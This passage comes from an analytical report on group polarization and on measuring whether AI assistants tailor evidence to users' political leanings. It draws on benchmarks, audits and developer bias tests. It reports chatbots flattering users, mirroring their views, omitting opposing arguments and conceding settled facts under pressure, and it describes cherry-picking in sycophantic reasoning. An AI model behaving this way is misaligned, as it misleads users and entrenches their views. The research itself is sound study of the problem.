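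A recent simulation gives less support to the explanation based on arguments. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes group discussions among people simulated by a language model, each of whom could be given a one-sentence rule of behaviour. A rule that made them readier to accept arguments they had not heard before changed the group's shift by 0.19 scale points, which did not meet the study's standard for an established effect. A rule that added pressure to conform reduced the shift by 0.23 points and was the only one to meet that standard. This result fits Alison's reluctance to stand out better than it fits a wish to be ahead of the average. However, a sentence in a prompt only crudely represents a psychological process, and a language model's simulated conformity is poor evidence of how people conform.

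### Group norms

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, starts from the idea that people sometimes think of themselves more as members of a group than as individuals. They then move towards the position they regard as typical of that group. This is the position that best combines closeness to fellow members with distance from outsiders, so it can differ from the group's average. Turner measured how typical a position is by dividing its average distance from the outsiders by its average distance from the other members.

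Suppose four supporters of the driving charge stand at +1, +2, +3 and +4, and their opponents stand at −2. The supporter at +3 is the most typical, with a ratio of 3.75, compared with 3 for those at +2 and +4 and 1.5 for the one at +1. If the group adopts her position, it moves outwards from its average of +2.5 to +3. If the opponents are instead campaigners at +5 who want to ban cars altogether, the supporter at +2 becomes the most typical, with a ratio of 2.25, and adopting that position moves the group inwards to +2.

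This reversal distinguishes the theory from the two older accounts, neither of which predicts that a group will change direction when only the outsiders change. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) therefore predicted that a group would become more cautious when facing a riskier group and riskier when facing a more cautious one, and that a group between the two would settle on its own average. They reported support for the theory, with participants converging on norms more extreme than their starting average on both risky and cautious problems.

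More recent work applies the idea to politics. According to *A theoretical framework for polarization as the gradual fragmentation of a divided society*, contact with outsiders strengthens people's adherence to their own group's norms, and strong identification with a group tends to predict polarization. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* adds that groups that have become more extreme in opposite directions then set themselves apart from each other, which turns group polarization into divergence. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, by contrast, two camps of students met in one room and closed most of the gap between them. They may have thought of themselves as one group of students discussing a problem, which party supporters would be less likely to do.

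### Repeating and thinking

Speaking in a discussion may also change the speaker's mind. Brauer and colleagues separated the effects of speaking and listening by controlling who said what to whom. In their first study, 140 students in groups of four talked in pairs, with each student speaking for 30 seconds per exchange. They discussed political issues on which their group broadly agreed. A fixed schedule set how often each student gave their opinion on an issue (zero to six times) and heard others' opinions on it (zero to five times).

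Afterwards the students rated every issue on a 29-point scale, which allows an extremity of up to 14. Adjusted for the students' starting positions, extremity was 5.81 on issues they had discussed and 4.84 on issues they had not, a difference of 0.97 points. Extremity rose by 0.09 points each time a student stated a view and by 0.21 for each additional person they heard from, although the second estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average student spoke 2.6 times on an issue and heard about it from 1.4 people, so speaking accounts for roughly 0.23 points of the difference and listening for roughly 0.29.

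Brauer and colleagues found that hearing an opinion more often had no reliable effect when they disregarded how many people it came from. Three people speaking once each shifted a listener's opinion more than one person speaking three times. Either classic theory can explain this, since three people offer more arguments than one and reveal more about the group's views.

Recordings of the sessions suggested that speaking mattered most when listeners reused the speaker's arguments. Brauer and colleagues tested this in a second study of 44 three-person groups, who talked more freely for 16 minutes. They secretly asked one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "I agree", or to avoid doing so, with half of the groups in each condition. Each statement of a view raised the speaker's extremity by 0.44 points in the reuse groups and by 0.14 in the avoidance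 groups, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The difference was only marginally significant until the researchers removed one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue. Members of the avoidance groups also reused each other's arguments fairly often despite the instructions, which probably reduced the contrast.

Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is validation, meaning that people conclude an argument must be good if someone else adopts it. They present this as an extension of persuasive arguments theory. It is a large extension, because a speaker's own arguments, which the speaker already knew, gain further weight when someone else takes them up.

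Attitudes may become more extreme even when people don't speak. Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that people who think about something for a while develop more extreme attitudes towards it than people who are distracted. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, asked whether this happens because thinking adds ideas that fit the initial attitude. Their 64 participants rated fictitious people described by four or eight adjectives, then either thought about them or did something else. Thinking may also make attitudes more extreme because people attend more to what fits their view and gradually disregard the rest. A supporter of the driving charge who knows three arguments for it and one against stands at +2. If she stops giving weight to the one against, she reaches +3 without having learned anything. Kuhn and Lao (1996) reported that,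 on issues where people polarized after reading new evidence, thinking about the issue without new evidence had the same effect.

### One machine in place of a group

An assistant is not obviously a peer and has no standing in the user's social circle, so a user has little reason to want to outdo it. But it can agree with her, tell her that most people agree, seem like an impartial authority, or get her to restate her view. Each of these could polarize opinion by a different process, and each can be tested by keeping the arguments the same and varying something else. Persuasive arguments theory predicts no difference in any row of the table below, provided that the user does not think of new reasons herself.

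| Process | What the experimenter varies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Whether the assistant says it agrees | Agreement makes users more extreme, unless they know that it agrees with everyone |
| Social comparison | The average opinion the assistant reports for the user's peers | Users who fall short of that average move outwards, and users already beyond it do not |
| Deference to authority | Which side the assistant's verdict favours | Users move towards the verdict, even when it goes against their leaning |
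| Self-categorization | Whether the assistant describes the issue as a contest between camps | Users who identify with a camp move towards its typical position |
| Repeated expression | How often users state their view, and whether the assistant repeats their reasons back | Extremity rises with each statement, and rises fastest when the assistant repeats the reasons |

Quillette's *conformity and the dangers of group polarization* (2019) lists corroboration as a separate process from information and social comparison. Someone who learns that another person has reached the same conclusion becomes more confident in it, and confidence makes it easier to take a stronger position. The added confidence can be reasonable if the other person judged independently. An assistant that fits its answers to the user has not judged independently, so its agreement is weak evidence, but a user who doesn't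 know this may count it as a second opinion.

Social comparison could work through an assistant if the assistant tells the user what other people think. "Most people in your city support the charge" makes no claim about the assistant's own standing, and Myers's participants needed only an average or a set of answers. The process does not depend on a visible audience either. Sia and colleagues (2002) found that groups polarized more when they talked by computer and could not see or identify each other, and attributed this partly to one-upmanship and partly to a larger number of new arguments. Comparison could also moderate opinions. If the assistant accurately reported that the whole city averages +0.5, a supporter at +3 would learn that she is unusual, and she might moderate her view if she dislikes seeming extreme. To make her view more extreme, the assistant would have to describe a like-minded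 group or exaggerate the consensus.

Deference to an authority polarizes people only if the authority gives them different verdicts, since a single verdict would draw everyone toward the same position. The effect of deference is also hard to separate from that of persuasive arguments, because the same reason may carry more weight when it comes from a source that users think is impartial. Giving users a verdict without reasons would test deference more cleanly, especially if a distracting task kept them from thinking of reasons for it, as in Burnstein and Vinokur's 1975 experiment.

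Repeated expression is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions about how people see machines. An assistant that begins each reply by summarizing the user's point does roughly what Brauer and colleagues asked their third group member to do. The effect might be weaker with a machine if repetition matters because it shows that another person found the argument convincing, since users may discount repetition from a program that paraphrases everything. The source should make little difference if repetition matters because it makes the argument easier to remember.

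The assistant could also give the user more time to think. People think about the issue while they wait for a reply or decide how to answer one, and Tesser's results suggest that this alone could make their views more extreme. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that spends the same time thinking about the issue without the assistant. Using a group that does an unrelated task instead would overstate the assistant's influence.

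### Do arguments matter more than positions?

Premise 1, that arguments move opinions more than knowledge of others' positions does, is probably true of the discussions psychologists have studied. Isenberg's averages favour it, as do the 1978 experiments on evenly split groups and Mäs and Flache's experiment, in which exchanging opinions alone did not widen the split. These three sources of evidence have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all favour the premise by accident.

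The premise that arguments drive the shift in opinion is more likely to hold for a conversation with an assistant than for a group. Research suggests that arguments tend to have more influence when people answer privately, consider factual questions and want to be correct, while other people's positions tend to have more influence when people answer publicly, consider questions of value and want harmony. Someone who asks an assistant how well congestion charges work is in a situation close to the one that favors arguments. Someone who asks whether the charges are fair is also asking in private, but the question is about values, so a report of what people like her believe might have more influence.

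However, Premise 1 compares arguments with only one rival explanation. Brauer and colleagues' estimates suggest that, in their first study, speaking contributed nearly as much to polarization as listening did, although speaking gives the speaker neither new arguments nor information about others' positions. Premise 1 could therefore be true even if arguments were not the main cause of polarization.

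## How to measure evidence selection in a model's answers

Premise 2 is that assistants choose arguments based on the user's leaning. Researchers can test this from the answers alone, without recruiting users.

### The procedure

1. List the true and relevant arguments on the question, and note which side each one supports. The driving charge has eight, four on each side.
2. Write two prompts that match word for word except for the leaning, such as "I'm leaning towards supporting the charge" and "I'm leaning towards opposing the charge". Keep the user's circumstances the same in both. A third prompt can leave the leaning out, but it may not be neutral, because models infer a leaning from small hints, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found.
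3. Send each prompt many times, always in a new conversation with no memory of the others.
4. Have a rater, either a person or another model, mark which of the listed arguments each answer mentions.
5. Compute the supporting share of each answer, and the selection gap across all of them.

The supporting share describes a single answer:

supporting share = supporting arguments mentioned / all arguments mentioned

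The selection gap describes how an assistant treats both kinds of user. Let m(for, supporter) be the average chance that an argument for the charge appears in an answer to a supporter, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then:

selection gap = ½ × {[m(for, supporter) − m(for, opponent)] + [m(against, opponent) − m(against, supporter)]}

Each square bracket takes the arguments on one side and compares how often the two users hear them. The same four rates also give the assistant's fixed lean:

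fixed lean = ½ × {[m(for, supporter) + m(for, opponent)] − [m(against, supporter) + m(against, opponent)]}

Here are the scores of three imaginary assistants on the driving charge. The one that tailors its answers gives the two residents the replies described at the start of the report.

| Assistant | Supporter hears | Opponent hears | Supporting shares | Selection gap | Fixed lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
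| Tailors its answers | 4 for, 1 against | 1 for, 4 against | 80% and 80% | 75 points | 0 |
| Favours the charge | 4 for, 1 against | The same | 80% and 20% | 0 | 75 points |
| Gives both sides equally | 2 for, 2 against | The same | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |

The supporting share is easy to understand, but its average across users can mislead. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same nine arguments that human activity is warming the climate and the same one against. If nine in ten users already accept the finding and the rest reject it, the average is 82%, although the assistant tailors nothing. Giving the two groups equal weight removes the problem, because a fixed answer's supporting shares for the two groups always add up to 100% and so average 50%.

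The selection gap avoids this problem by comparing how often the same argument appears in answers to supporters and in answers to opponents. It also cancels out differences in answer length. If supporters simply got longer answers than opponents, those answers would include more arguments on both sides, and the two bracketed terms in the formula would offset each other.

A single pair of answers proves little, because a model's answers vary between runs. If each answer mentions about a third of a pool of eight arguments, and mentions are independent, the standard error of the selection gap is about 7 points with ten answers per leaning and about 3 points with fifty.

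### Scoring 10,000 conversations

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for their 30 decisions. In the decision about how many paid counting jobs to take on, for example, the attractive hourly rate favoured taking more and the boredom of the work favoured taking fewer. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which of the listed arguments the chatbot had raised in about 10,000 conversations. Claude could also add arguments that were missing from the list.

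In each decision, the researchers labelled one option "up" and the other "down". Their regression results give four mention rates for the baseline chatbot, which imitated an ordinary consumer assistant.

| | Participant leans up | Participant leans down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument favours up | 41.0% | 26.9% | 14.1 points |
| Argument favours down | 24.5% | 39.1% | 14.6 points |

A participant had about a 40% chance of hearing any given supporting argument and about a 26% chance of hearing any given opposing one, so the selection gap is about 14 points. The 29-point figure that Conlon and Schwardmann report is a difference of differences. The chatbot mentioned arguments for up 16.5 points more often than arguments for down among participants who leaned up, and 12.2 points less often among those who leaned down. The difference between +16.5 and −12.2 is 28.7 points, twice the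 selection gap.

Both figures are valid measures of tailoring, but only the smaller one is a difference between two probabilities. The method that produces the larger figure would give the imaginary assistant that tailors its answers a score of 150 points, and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 100 points.

By the same calculation, the selection gap doubled to about 29 points when the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Supporting arguments increased only slightly, from about 40% to 45%, while opposing ones fell from about 26% to 15%. The extra one-sidedness therefore came mostly from leaving out opposing arguments. The average supporting share rose from 62% to 77%.

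Full conversations are imperfect evidence because what a chatbot raises depends partly on what the participant has just said. For example, a supporter who asks only about benefits will hear about benefits. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also scored the chatbot's first replies to 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each decision. The selection gap in these replies was about 12 points, so most of the tailoring did not depend on how participants steered the conversation.

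The researchers sent the same 60 messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model raised more supporting than opposing arguments on average. This cannot be because users happened to favour the side with more arguments, since each model answered one message from each side of every decision. About 65% of the models had a lower supporting share than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none came near the version the researchers made more sycophantic. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend.

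Two features of the comparison probably make the models look more alike than they are. The rater found no listed argument in 24.4% of replies, and the researchers assigned these a supporting share of 50%, which pulls every score towards the middle. A model that scores 60% overall, with a typical proportion of empty replies, has a share of about 63% in the replies that contain arguments. Models with more empty replies look more balanced than they are. All the models also had instructions to keep replies to around two sentences, which leaves little room for a second side. Longer answers could be more balanced or could contain more supporting arguments. The comparison dates from May 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

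### Errors in marking and listing arguments

Two careful readers often disagree about whether an answer mentions an argument. Conlon and Schwardmann had four research assistants check a sample of 160 conversations. Pairs of assistants agreed on 73% of the marks, and the model agreed with the assistants on 79%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most listed arguments are absent from most conversations. The assistants marked 31% of the arguments as present, and two people who each ticked 31% at random would agree 57% of the time. After correction for chance, pairs of assistants achieved about 37% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the model and the assistants achieved about 51%.

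Random errors make the selection gap look smaller than it is. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that the agreement figures fit a model that is right 93% of the time and people who are right 84% of the time. If the model errs equally often on arguments that are present and arguments that are absent, its errors shrink every difference to 86% of its true size, so a measured gap of 14 points corresponds to a true gap of about 17.

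Biased errors are more worrying because they could create a gap where none exists. The model scored conversations that included the participants' own messages, which showed which way each person leaned. Praise for the user's instinct at the start of a reply might also lead the model to score a half-stated supporting argument as complete. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing the user's messages and the praise before giving an answer to the rater. They can also write test answers that present the same arguments in a warm and a neutral tone, then check that both versions get the same score.

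Drawing up the list of arguments is harder, because the available arguments are seldom split evenly between the two sides and there is no natural rule for where one argument stops and the next begins. Conlon and Schwardmann list eight arguments for paying more extra for a hybrid car and three for paying less. An assistant that mentioned all eleven to everyone would have a supporting share of 73% with a user who leans towards paying more and 27% with a user who leans towards paying less. Splitting "it cuts traffic" into "it shortens car journeys" and "it frees up road space" would change the supporting share of an answer about the driving charge. It would not create a selection gap, because an answer that is the same for everyone has a gap of zero however finely the researcher divides the list.

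Some of the listed arguments describe the same fact in opposite ways. For example, another of the 30 decisions concerns a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning, and its list includes "good chance of winning the prize" on one side and "low odds of winning the prize" on the other. If a chatbot tells one user that 50% is a good chance and tells another that it is a poor one, it is framing the same fact to suit each user, but the scoring counts two different arguments. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect framing rather than evidence selection.

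Researchers can also put an argument on the wrong side, so that it subtracts from the gap instead of adding to it. The experiment included a question about the smallest payment a participant would accept to give up a carbon offset. The buttons wrongly linked a small payment to valuing the offset highly, when someone who values it highly should demand more. Participants seem to have followed the wording, and removing the question hardly changed the main results. With only a few questions, one such error could have reversed the finding.

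Nobody can list every argument, but researchers can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 arguments and another, working separately, lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's arguments. If it also found about half of all arguments, then its 15 imply a total of about 30. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious arguments.

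Researchers can save some of this work by using an existing list of arguments. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) uses hundreds of human-written arguments on 107 contested issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that presents both sides of public debates. These arguments existed before anyone scored a model with them, so a researcher cannot choose the list to suit the result. But ProCon's editors chose which arguments to include, and the issues come from American debates.

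### What counting leaves out

Two answers with the same number of reasons on each side can affect a reader very differently. Suppose an assistant gives supporters of the driving charge the two strongest reasons for it and the two weakest against it, and gives opponents the two weakest for it and the two strongest against it. The assistant is plainly tailoring the evidence, even though every supporting share is 50% and the average selection gap is zero.

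One remedy is to look at each argument separately. Here the strongest arguments would have gaps of +100 points and the weakest gaps of −100, which cancel out only in the average. Another is to weight the arguments:

weighted supporting share = total weight of supporting arguments mentioned / total weight of all arguments mentioned

If the strong arguments have a weight of 3 and the weak ones a weight of 1, the weighted supporting share is 6/8, or 75%. The weights could come from people who rate how persuasive each argument is. The raters should include people from both sides of the question, because people tend to find arguments for their own side stronger.

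The length and position of each argument matter too. An assistant can give three paragraphs to cleaner air and half a sentence to costs, or leave the costs until a final line that a hurried reader skips. Researchers can record how many words each argument gets and where it first appears, then compare these between the two users, as they do with mentions.

Hedging can weaken an argument without removing it. "The charge will hurt shops" and "some people worry that the charge could affect certain shops" both count as one mention. A claim that rests on a large official evaluation also counts the same as one that rests on a single shopkeeper's complaint. Raters could score how confident each statement sounds and how good its source is, but they would disagree more. Even overall tone is hard to judge consistently. The research assistants' ratings of how flattering a conversation was correlated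 at only 0.22.

An argument's novelty depends on the reader as well as the text, so raters cannot score it from an answer alone. To account for novelty, as persuasive arguments theory requires, researchers would have to ask users which arguments they knew before the conversation.

### What would count as fair

A selection gap of zero does not make an answer fair, because an assistant could mislead everyone in the same way. Fairness could mean presenting equal numbers of arguments on each side, giving every user the same evidence, or matching the balance of the answer to the weight of the evidence. On a settled empirical question, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, an answer can meet one of these standards and fail another.

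| Arguments for and against the finding | Equal counts | Same evidence for every user | In proportion to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 for everyone | Met | Met | Not met |
| 9 and 1 for everyone | Not met | Met | Met |
| 1 and 9 for everyone | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 9 and 1 for those who accept it, 5 and 5 for those who doubt it | Met only for doubters | Not met | Met only for those who accept it |

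Counting arguments equally works badly when scientists largely agree on a finding. Five arguments on each side would suggest that scientists are evenly divided, an error known as false balance. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado makes this objection to OpenAI's test of political bias, noting that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory. Giving every user the same evidence is not enough either, because a model could give everyone one argument for the finding and nine against. Only presenting each side in proportion to the evidence for it gives the right answer on its own. Requiring the same evidence for every user then prevents exceptions for those who doubt the finding.

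No body of evidence settles a dispute about values, such as whether it is fair to charge a cleaner and a banker the same amount to drive into the city, so there is no obvious basis for dividing space proportionally between the sides. Space could be proportional to public support, but then the answer would change from one country to the next, and a new moral argument would get almost no space. Giving each side the same number of arguments works better, although the count depends on how finely one divides the arguments. It also assumes that there are two sides, when someone might reject the charge because they think rationing entry by permit would be fairer.

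Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) suggests a standard for such cases that doesn't require counting arguments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. Two good arguments for a position might meet this standard when five weak ones would not.

Many real questions mix facts and values. An answer about the driving charge should follow the studies on the factual question of whether it cuts traffic, and give the best case for each main position on the value question of whether its burden is fair. In both parts, supporters and opponents should get the same evidence. To apply this rule, someone must decide which questions are settled, and people who reject a scientific consensus will dispute that decision too.

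Requiring the same evidence for every user can rule out good advice. An adviser who knew that a supporter had already considered the benefits might usefully spend the whole answer on the drawbacks. An assistant that did this for supporters, and spent its answers to opponents on the benefits, would have a negative selection gap. It would still be choosing evidence by the user's leaning, but in a way that should bring people closer together.

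### Developers' tests

AI companies now run their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers on five kinds of bias. One of these, "asymmetric coverage", is close to selective evidence presentation. It occurs when an answer emphasizes one perspective or omits others, although several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a one-sided account. Counting only legitimate perspectives partly meets the objection about flat-earth theory, but the grading model has to judge which perspectives are legitimate.

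On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially liberal ones, and asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, the estimate would be consistent with bias in almost a tenth of those political responses.

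This test should detect strong user-dependent selection, because an answer that dropped the conservative case after a charged liberal question would get a worse score. It could miss weaker selection. The grader scores each answer separately, so two answers that each tilt slightly towards the user may both look acceptable, even though comparing them would reveal the pattern. The published averages also combine tilts towards the user with tilts that are the same for everyone. The NEPC commentary also notes that adding a slant changes the question. One conservative prompt on immigration is about the biggest costs of an open border, while the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. Good answers to these two questions would contain different arguments even if the assistant ignored the user's politics.

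Anthropic's test directly compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political positions, such as essays in favour of each party's health policy. A grading model assesses whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It rated 97% of pairs even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

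Newer Claude models score higher for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for its predecessor, both without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. In October the company put three later models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, at 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran 36 mirror-image prompt pairs of its own, and an outside judge rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With only 36 pairs, even a model with a perfect result could have a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

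These scores are a poor measure of user-dependent selection, because an assistant that tailored its evidence perfectly to each user could get full marks. The two residents' answers have equal depth and equally strong evidence, so they would count as even-handed despite a selection gap of 75 points. The test detects a fixed lean, as when a model writes a detailed essay for one party and a thin one for the other. Many of its prompts also ask openly for a one-sided case, which an assistant should supply. Mythos 5.1 gained mainly on prompts of this kind, which asked it to write a humorous story arguing a position or to convince the user of one.

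Anthropic's second measure, the proportion of answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives, comes closer. It ranged from 31% to 46% for the four best models in 2025. However, the single objection each resident heard would probably count as acknowledgment, so the measure would detect total omission but not a ratio of four to one.

Graders also differ about what counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes rated these answers as even-handed. A checklist of arguments would make such cases easier to settle, since an evasive answer mentions few or none.

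### Independent benchmarks

Tests from outside the AI companies have mostly measured fixed lean, meaning a slant that is the same for every user. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, classified each text as neutral, positive or negative, and compared the results with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. An average near the middle does not rule out tailoring, because a model that took each user's side would produce the same average if its users were evenly split.

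Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, distinguish assistants that have a fixed position from those that mirror the user. A language model talks to an assistant for five turns while playing a user who agrees with a claim, disagrees with it or is undecided. A second model then judges the assistant's final position. The assistant counts as having a fixed position if the verdict is the same for all three users, and as mirroring if the verdict follows the user's view. The 38 topics, all in Brazilian Portuguese, include value disputes such as abortion and settled questions such as vaccine safety, so a researcher can check whether assistants still mirror users when the evidence is clear. Across 13 assistants, the median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued a case. Tests that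 score only one reply to one prompt, as Anthropic's does, could miss much of this mirroring.

The benchmark detects positions that change with the user, but Nogueira and colleagues score the assistant's final stance, not the arguments it mentioned. An assistant could concede the point after giving a full account of both sides, or stay officially neutral while listing reasons for only one. Marking the arguments in the same transcripts would help with this problem. Users who argue a case also supply facts, so some of the change in the assistant's stance may be a reasonable response to evidence. Using the short statement of leaning from Conlon and Schwardmann's opening messages would help with that.

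Triedman and Shmatikov deliberately keep the user's leaning out of their prompts, so their benchmark cannot detect user-dependent selection. They vary the documents that a model reads before it answers, and find that one authoritative source can easily change the model's stance. This matters for any assistant that searches the web, because if a supporter's wording leads it to retrieve mostly favourable pages, it can summarize them faithfully and still give her a one-sided answer. OpenAI left web search out of its test, so the test could not detect selection during retrieval. To detect it, researchers would have to run the matched prompts with search switched on and mark the arguments in both the retrieved pages and the final answer.

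## Whether and why assistants fit evidence to the user

Conlon and Schwardmann's selection gap of about 14 points and the similar tilt in 54 other models both appeared when users said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest. Politics is a harder test of premise 2 because people often discuss it with an assistant without naming their side, and AI companies have good reason to keep political answers even-handed.

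### The AI Pandering audit

James Bisbee and three colleagues at Vanderbilt University ran such a test in early 2026 for *AI Pandering*. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the user in conversations with ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, and with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. The simulated user had one of five political personas, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. It argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety and tried to persuade the chatbot, but never stated its ideology. The researchers ran each of the fifteen combinations of persona and tone 100 times.

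In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and the rate of agreement ranged from 50% to 98% across the combinations of persona and tone. The personas rarely changed their views, so the movement was mostly one-sided.

This is evidence of agreement, and it is fairly weak. A conversation counted as ending in agreement when the persona used a codeword to signal that it had convinced the chatbot, so the persona judged its own success. Many of the personas' claims were also easy to accept. The populist persona believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal persona believed that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could accept both without changing its account of the evidence.

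The researchers then asked factual questions in the same session, including whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied it in more than 85% of answers to centrist and liberal personas, but in only 60–70% of answers to the most conservative one. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberal personas to 65% for the most conservative one. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. This is mostly hedging, but mentioning allegations to some users and not others is a mild form of selective presentation.

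On better-settled questions, the open answers hardly varied. ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good in nearly every conversation, and its explanations of global warming showed no political pattern. The chatbots' confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, varied more with the persona. But a model that rates its confidence at 90 for one user and 100 for another may still give both the same reasons.

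The recommendations come closest to evidence selection. The researchers classified news outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the company AllSides. Grok made 81% of its left-wing recommendations to the two liberal personas and 95% of its right-wing recommendations to the two conservative personas. ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations, but both assistants had a fixed lean as well. ChatGPT offered liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of personas, and Grok did the same with conservative outlets, particularly Fox News.

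Book recommendations followed a similar pattern. The most conservative persona received 53% of ChatGPT's recommendations of conservative authors, and the most liberal persona received 2%. ChatGPT spread its recommendations of liberal authors more evenly, with 29% going to the most liberal persona and 14% to the most conservative.

However, an outlet or a book is a source of arguments, and the user still has to read it. A recommendation also depends partly on what the user would enjoy. For example, 39% of ChatGPT's health-food restaurant recommendations went to the most liberal persona, when an even split would have been 20%. Those recommendations aren't selective evidence, but they show how readily the model infers a user's tastes from their politics.

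Simulated users express their views more clearly and consistently than real people do, so the researchers treat the estimates from these simulations as an upper limit. They also looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations with older ChatGPT models. They listed 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and used them to score the user's and the chatbot's wording in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective. Each one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in the chatbot's, and adjusting for topic, country and model made no difference. When they compared conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42.

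The WildChat result shows that chatbots pick up real users' vocabulary, which is a form of framing. A chatbot that writes "death tax" to one person and "estate tax" to another may still give both the same arguments. To find out whether the arguments differ too, researchers would have to label them in these conversations, as Conlon and Schwardmann did in theirs.

### From agreement to selection

Earlier work measured how often chatbots agreed with an opinion, but not what reasons they gave. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, feminism, abortion and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. A fixed lean towards these causes can't explain the whole result, because 199 of the opinions were in favour and 134 against, so a chatbot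 that always took the favourable side would have agreed only about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The chatbots tested are now obsolete (the best known was ChatGPT with GPT-3.5).

Nogueira and colleagues' benchmark of mirroring covers newer models and shows how much they differ.

| Assistant | Mirrors a user who asks for its opinion | Mirrors a user who argues a case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
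| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |

Most assistants held to the scientific consensus when asked for their opinion, but some conceded when users persistently disputed vaccine safety, climate change or evolution. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead opposed whichever side the user argued on about a fifth of the 38 topics. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that heavy mirroring of users' views results from training and that developers can reduce it.

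In one of their transcripts, a user argued for decriminalizing abortion, and by the fourth turn Claude Opus 4.6 had said it would "stop playing devil's advocate". An assistant that agrees with the user and gives up that role may also stop mentioning opposing arguments. If this is typical, assistants should become more selective as a conversation goes on.

A model may also adopt the user's position first and then look for reasons to support it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines the written reasoning of sycophantic models, identifies cherry-picking as one way they rationalize an answer, listing only the advantages of the chosen option and ignoring those of the other. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, found that models similarly started from the client's version of events and used their legal knowledge to support it, sometimes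 inventing support. Their memos could cover the client's story thoroughly without correcting the disputed parts.

### Training on human approval

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute sycophancy to training that rewards the answers people prefer. This training could lead assistants to present evidence selectively in two ways. A rater who supports the driving charge may prefer an answer with four reasons for it and one against, without noticing what is missing. Or raters may reward only agreement, and the model may then choose arguments that support the position it has taken.

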